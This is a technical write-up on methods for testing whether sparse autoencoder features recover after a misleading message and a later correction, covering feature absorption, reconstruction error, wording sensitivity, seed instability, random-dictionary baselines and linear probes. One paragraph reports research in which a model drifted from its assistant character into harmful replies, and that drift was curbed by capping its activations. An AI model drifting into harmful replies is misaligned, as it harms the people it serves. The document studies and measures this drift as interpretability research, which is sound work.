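These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are. Ronge and colleagues also fixed the random seed and showed short continuations. A small disturbance could change which sport the model names, so the switch to soccer may have nothing to do with tennis. It would be more informative to measure the probability of "tennis" at each strength and compare it with the probability when steering along random directions. Even so, the examples are a good reason to test a feature at several strengths and with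 several questions.

Steering towards one concept can also affect related concepts. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering towards sadness changed how strongly the model represented anger, and the size of the effects varied with steering strength.

### Restoring what the misleading message removed

If a misleading message harms a model's judgement by weakening certain features, restoring those features should improve the judgement. To test this, a researcher would choose a set of features $S$ on other conversations and record their activations at the final question, both in the contaminated conversation and in a matched control. The researcher would then repeat the contaminated run with

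$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in S}\left(f_j^{\text{control}} - f_j\right) d_j$$

If a feature's activation is 4 in the control and 1 after contamination, restoring the control's value adds 3 times the feature's direction to the activation vector. The rest of the vector stays the same, including anything the SAE fails to capture. Using the control's values also avoids choosing an arbitrary strength for the intervention.

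Selected features need to be compared with random features that activate about as often, using a total change to the vector of the same length, because random features can have the larger effect. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues intervened at the last token of the prompt, random features shifted the gap between the right answer's score and the best wrong answer's score by 0.237 on average, compared with 0.154 for their selected features. Features chosen by an adapted error detector called HalluSAE shifted it by 1.760, but in 3,650 tests they corrected only five wrong answers and made nine right answers wrong, so a large effect on the scores is not evidence of better judgement.

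| Restoring the chosen features | Equal-sized random change | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement returns | No improvement | The chosen features are sufficient to restore it in these conversations |
| Judgement returns | Judgement returns | Many disturbances weaken the message's effect |
| No improvement | No improvement | The features are not sufficient, or the edit came too late to matter |

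After the first result, the researcher would still need to check that the features don't simply make the model more approving. The charger in the battery conversation is faulty, so if restoring the features also makes the model call it reliable, they are pushing the model towards a favourable answer whatever the evidence. The researcher should also word some questions so that "no" is the favourable answer.

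Lu and colleagues came close to this test. They replayed the user messages from conversations in which a model had drifted from its usual assistant character, this time keeping its activations within a set range along the assistant axis. The replies became less harmful, but the limit applied at every token from the start. The experiment therefore shows that an intervention can prevent drift, but doesn't show whether one can restore a judgement already lost. The ablations in Gemma 3 were applied after one-sided comments, but the researchers measured whether other features returned, not whether the judgement did.

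To support a claim of failed recovery, researchers need to run the same test after the correction. If the judgement is still poor, and restoring the features repairs it while random changes don't, the missing activity probably matters. If the judgement has recovered but the features remain low, there is nothing to repair, so researchers can instead lower the same features in the matched control. If the judgement stays good there too, it probably doesn't depend on the missing activity, unless other features now do the same job.

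## Why a feature reading may not be comparable across contexts

A feature can also stay low after a correction because the SAE uses other features for the same concept in the new context, or none at all. The reading is then low even if the model represents the concept as strongly as before. This can happen in several ways, and each needs its own check.

### A more specific feature takes over

SAE training penalises active features, so it favours dictionaries that describe a vector with fewer of them. When one concept always comes with another, as "starts with S" always comes with "short", the SAE can use one fewer feature. It builds the "starts with S" direction into its feature for "short" and leaves the general "starts with S" feature off for that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

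The same effect appeared in an experiment with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features learned one for each. When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the first feature switched off whenever the second concept was present, and the second feature's direction became the sum of both concepts' directions.

Something similar could happen in the battery conversation. Here the first number in a vector stands for "this finding has good support" and the second for "someone has answered an objection to it". If the second concept always came with the first in the SAE's training texts, in a ratio of 3 to 4, the SAE may have learned a feature for the combination.

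| Last message | Vector | General feature, direction (1, 0) | Specific feature, direction (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified results | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Colleague's remark | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Correction | (4, 3) | 0 | 5 |

The support in the vector has fully recovered, from 1 to 4, but measured on the general feature, retention is 0% and recovery is −33%. Recording the encoder's output before the threshold doesn't fix this mismatch. With encoder weights of (1, −1.5), the general feature's output after the correction is −0.5, because the encoder has learned to suppress the feature in exactly this case.

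A better check is to add up what all the features contribute along the concept's direction $w$, which could come from a linear probe:

$$C = \sum_j f_j\,(d_j \cdot w)$$

With $w = (1, 0)$, the total is 4, then 1, then $5 \times 0.8 = 4$. This also works for feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one feature into several that each cover different contexts. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models splitting and absorption mathematically, and in both models the combined contribution stays the same.

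### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues' main example comes from an SAE with about 16,000 features at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature is active on most words that start with "S" but inactive on "short", where a feature for that word is active and carries the information about the first letter instead. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as similar to a probe for the letter as the first feature's is, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, and the effect disappeared once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from that feature.

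Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature clearly dominates. It also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

First letters are very different from judgements about evidence, and later results are more mixed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeated the test on other SAEs and also found more absorption with greater width and sparsity. But the absorption rate never exceeded 7.8% in the SAEs with the simplest activation rule. In the sparsest of these, the main features were active on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, and no other feature replaced them on the rest. An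 inactive feature therefore doesn't always have a replacement, and when it doesn't, the total $C$ would be low too.

Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, reduce the problem. In a toy model in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), general features stayed active regardless of which specific features were active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites tests on Gemma 2 2B in which these SAEs had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for their Gemma 3 SAEs, so absorption is probably a smaller problem in those SAEs than the 2024 results suggest.

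Specific features can also give way to a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this saves cost. Suppose $k$ related concepts are present, each consisting of a shared direction and its own deviation of size $\alpha$, and each active feature costs $\lambda$. Describing every concept separately costs $\lambda k$. Using only the shared direction costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, which is cheaper when

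$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha^2 = 0.5$, the limit is 1.0 with two concepts and 0.67 with four. Concepts that usually appear together are therefore more likely to lose their own features. Zhang and colleagues also mixed the activations of up to four related concepts in Pythia-160M, and the shared direction became more active with each added concept. A correction that mentions the charger, the cells and the test could likewise make a general battery feature more active just by naming more things related to batteries.

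A feature can also turn off when its concept is combined with another. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial concepts, first alone and then in pairs. In narrow SAEs, some features that were active for a single concept turned off in the pair, while few unexpected ones turned on. Wider SAEs generally did better, but greater width also increases absorption, so no single width avoids both problems.

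### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ differs from the model's vector $x$ by an error $e$. The projection on a concept's direction therefore has two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

$w \cdot \hat{x}$ is the total $C$ over the whole dictionary, apart from the decoder's constant offset. Suppose $w \cdot x$ is 4.0 both before the misleading message and after the correction, but the reconstruction accounts for 3.6 of it the first time and only 1.5 the second time, leaving 2.5 in the error. Retention measured from the features is then 42%, although the concept hasn't weakened.

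An SAE's published quality score may not reveal this. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the huge values that many models have in a few entries of their vectors at certain tokens. These values can make a single direction account for most of the variation between vectors. In the middle layers of ten models, its share $s$ was between 70% and 99.9%. An SAE that rebuilds this direction accurately gets an excellent score even if it rebuilds everything else poorly:

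$$\text{error outside the main direction} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1-s}$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. For the Gemma 3 SAEs, the error outside this direction was typically 2.1 times the overall error. An overall error of 10% would therefore mean an error of about 21% in the part of the vector where most concepts probably lie.

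Researchers can check for this by reporting $w \cdot x$ next to the feature readings, or by training a probe on the error vectors alone. If that probe detects the concept after the correction, the dictionary has missed information that the model still has. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a related comparison using probes for harmful requests. On new kinds of prompts, probes trained on SAE reconstructions did significantly worse than probes trained on the original vectors, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded relevant information.

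### Readings that change with the wording

Even a small change of wording can replace many of the active features. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this on short texts in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using changes that left the general meaning intact. After harmless rewording, 66% to 73% of the most active features were still among the most active. When the researchers searched for small changes that would disrupt the SAE, the overlap fell to roughly 20% to 30%.

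The model's own activations appeared much more stable. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect broad properties, such as whether a text was about business or had a positive tone. The disruptive changes raised the rate at which the probes missed these properties by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in four of twelve tests did not raise it.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between SAEs and the model. A probe's score can fall a lot without changing a yes/no result, whereas the overlap falls with every feature that drops out of the list. Some of those features may also represent details that changed with the wording. Harmless rewording didn't switch on or off any of the individual features the researchers selected, so strong single features may be more reliable than the whole list.

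The overlap between two sets of features, one of the measures that Long and colleagues used for deceptive prompts, is a poor measure of persistence on its own, because differences in wording alone could produce an overlap of, say, 70% between the baseline and the corrected conversation. A researcher can estimate the effect of wording by writing each message in several ways, keeping the final question the same, and measuring how much the readings vary. A drop in overlap no larger than this variation is not evidence that the misleading message had an effect.

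### Conversations longer than the training texts

Researchers often train SAEs on fairly short pieces of text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) trained SAEs for GPT-2 and GPT-4 on 64 tokens at a time, and *Llama Scope* (2024) used 1,024 for Llama 3.1 8B. A conversation with a few long messages is longer than either.

*Llama Scope* also tested its SAEs on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the average error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The error levelled off at around that length. *Gemma Scope* (2024) found a similar pattern for the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, where the error grew with token position and gradually levelled off.

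These changes are modest, but they are averages over all kinds of content, so the error for one concept could grow much more. The rise from 50 to 55 also means a count of active features can go up by 10% just because the text is longer.

McDougall and colleagues evaluated their Gemma 3 SAEs on sequences of 1,024 tokens and give no error figures for longer text. For the instruction-tuned models, they fine-tuned the SAEs on the models' own replies to real users' prompts. This should help the SAEs handle conversational style, but not necessarily long conversations. The Llama figures are therefore only a rough guide to long conversations with Gemma 3.

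If the SAE's reconstruction error grows with conversation length, a feature may seem to fade as messages accumulate, even when the model's representation stays the same. A matched control of equal length removes most of this effect. Comparing the SAE's error at the final question in both runs is still worthwhile, because a conversation full of contradictory claims may be harder to reconstruct than a neutral one.

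### Another dictionary may give another result

Two SAEs trained on the same data from the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on a feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

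Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features recurred in almost all of them or almost none. The unstable features often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the vector space in every SAE. Reading a group of related features together should therefore be more reproducible than reading one.

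In apparent contrast, Delisle and Tan found that the most important features, those whose ablation most harmed the model's predictions, were the least reproducible. In five of the ten models, 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another dictionary, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. This is probably because each SAE rebuilds the dominant direction from a different set of features, whose other components cancel out. Removing one feature disrupts this cancellation and badly harms the model's predictions.

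The two results are compatible because this problem mainly affects the very top of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found a weak tendency for more important features to be more reproducible. After they excluded features that partly aligned with the dominant direction, 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 had a match. The two Gemma 2 models, in which this direction is less dominant, didn't have the problem.

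A feature that seems never to recover may therefore have no counterpart in a second dictionary, and its failure to recover may be weak evidence about the model. Researchers can check this by repeating the test with another seed and another width. They should choose features by the same rule in each dictionary, on separate texts, then compare the conclusions.

This would be fairly easy for the Gemma 3 tests with one-sided comments, because McDougall and colleagues released SAEs of several widths for four layers of each model, including versions with different seeds for one combination of width and sparsity. Those layers include the ones where bigsnarfdude read features, which are layer 22 of the 4B model and layers 31 and 41 of the 12B model.

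### What a random dictionary can do

A feature with a convincing label may still not match anything the model represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial vectors built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

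The test may be harder in one way than finding directions in a real model, because its vectors had only 100 entries and so 20 directions overlapped a lot. Vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries. TopK also recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally common, so it doesn't always fail. Still, "this finding has good support" is probably a rare concept, so the closest feature in the dictionary might be for something more common, such as positive results in general.

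For real models, Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by fixing or restricting parts of the SAE at random values. In one version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Their headline results, mainly for Gemma 2 2B, show little difference between trained SAEs and the baselines:

| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline |
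|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a written label predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The strongest baseline is only partly random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees from where it started. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction it was initially unrelated to, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. With completely fixed decoder directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so the SAEs in the strongest baseline had learned something useful beyond what random directions provide.

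In one comparison, however, single features with fixed random directions detected concepts as well as trained features did, with an accuracy of 0.70. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues use their results to criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, not to argue against using them.

Researchers could use the same baselines to test claims about persistence by repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of features, with a dictionary whose directions are fixed at random. If the random dictionary also produces features that collapse after a misleading message and don't return after a correction, the original result is weak evidence about any particular concept.

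### Features compared with probes

A linear probe on the original vector doesn't use a dictionary, so it avoids absorption and reconstruction error. It can also be more accurate. In Smith and colleagues' 2025 tests on Gemma 2 9B, linear probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly, while no single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 SAE features could fit the training data, but they did distinctly worse than probes on the original vector when tested on new types of prompts. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

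Smith and colleagues cite negative results for SAEs in three other areas, including steering, which Wu and colleagues tested with the AxBench benchmark. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also lists several studies in which SAE features did worse than methods trained on labelled examples.

There is still a reasonable case for SAEs. SAE features helped Smith and colleagues find and remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. Otherwise, the linear probes might have relied on the formatting and done worse. A more charitable explanation of the result is that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. A probe would then succeed by combining many cues, and the SAE would correctly have no single feature for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour, though they made fundamental SAE research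 a lower priority.

Newer methods have fixed some flaws but haven't closed this gap. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the vectors before training SAEs on them, then added it back. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that were reproducible to between 73% and 99.5%. But when they used 20 features to detect subjects, emotions and sentiment, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

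SAE features are therefore better for finding what might have changed in a conversation, and probes are better for measuring how much of it recovers.

### When the same reading means something else

Probes depend on their training examples, which may be shorter or simpler than the conversation under study. More importantly, a probe's direction can stop tracking the concept, as may have happened in the chakras conversation. The score still correctly measures how far the vector extends along that direction, but it no longer means the same thing about the concept. A better reconstruction or a larger dictionary cannot correct this.

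A researcher can test for such a change using findings already known to have good or poor evidence, half of each, and asking the model about each one after the same misleading message and correction. The original probe should still tell the two groups apart. The researcher also fits a new probe on some of these examples and tests it on the others.

| Original probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
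|---|---|---|
| Separates the groups | Separates the groups | The reading has kept its meaning |
| Fails or reverses them | Separates the groups | The information is there, but along another direction |
| Fails | Fails | A linear probe can't read the information at this token |

The new probe could succeed by detecting the answer the model is about to give, so the examples should include some where the model answers wrongly. The examples should also stay close to the subject of the conversation, because the readings in the chakras conversation reversed only for questions on that topic. For the battery conversation, good examples would be other coatings, each with its own test results. The same examples can show whether an SAE feature still separates well-supported findings from poorly supported ones.
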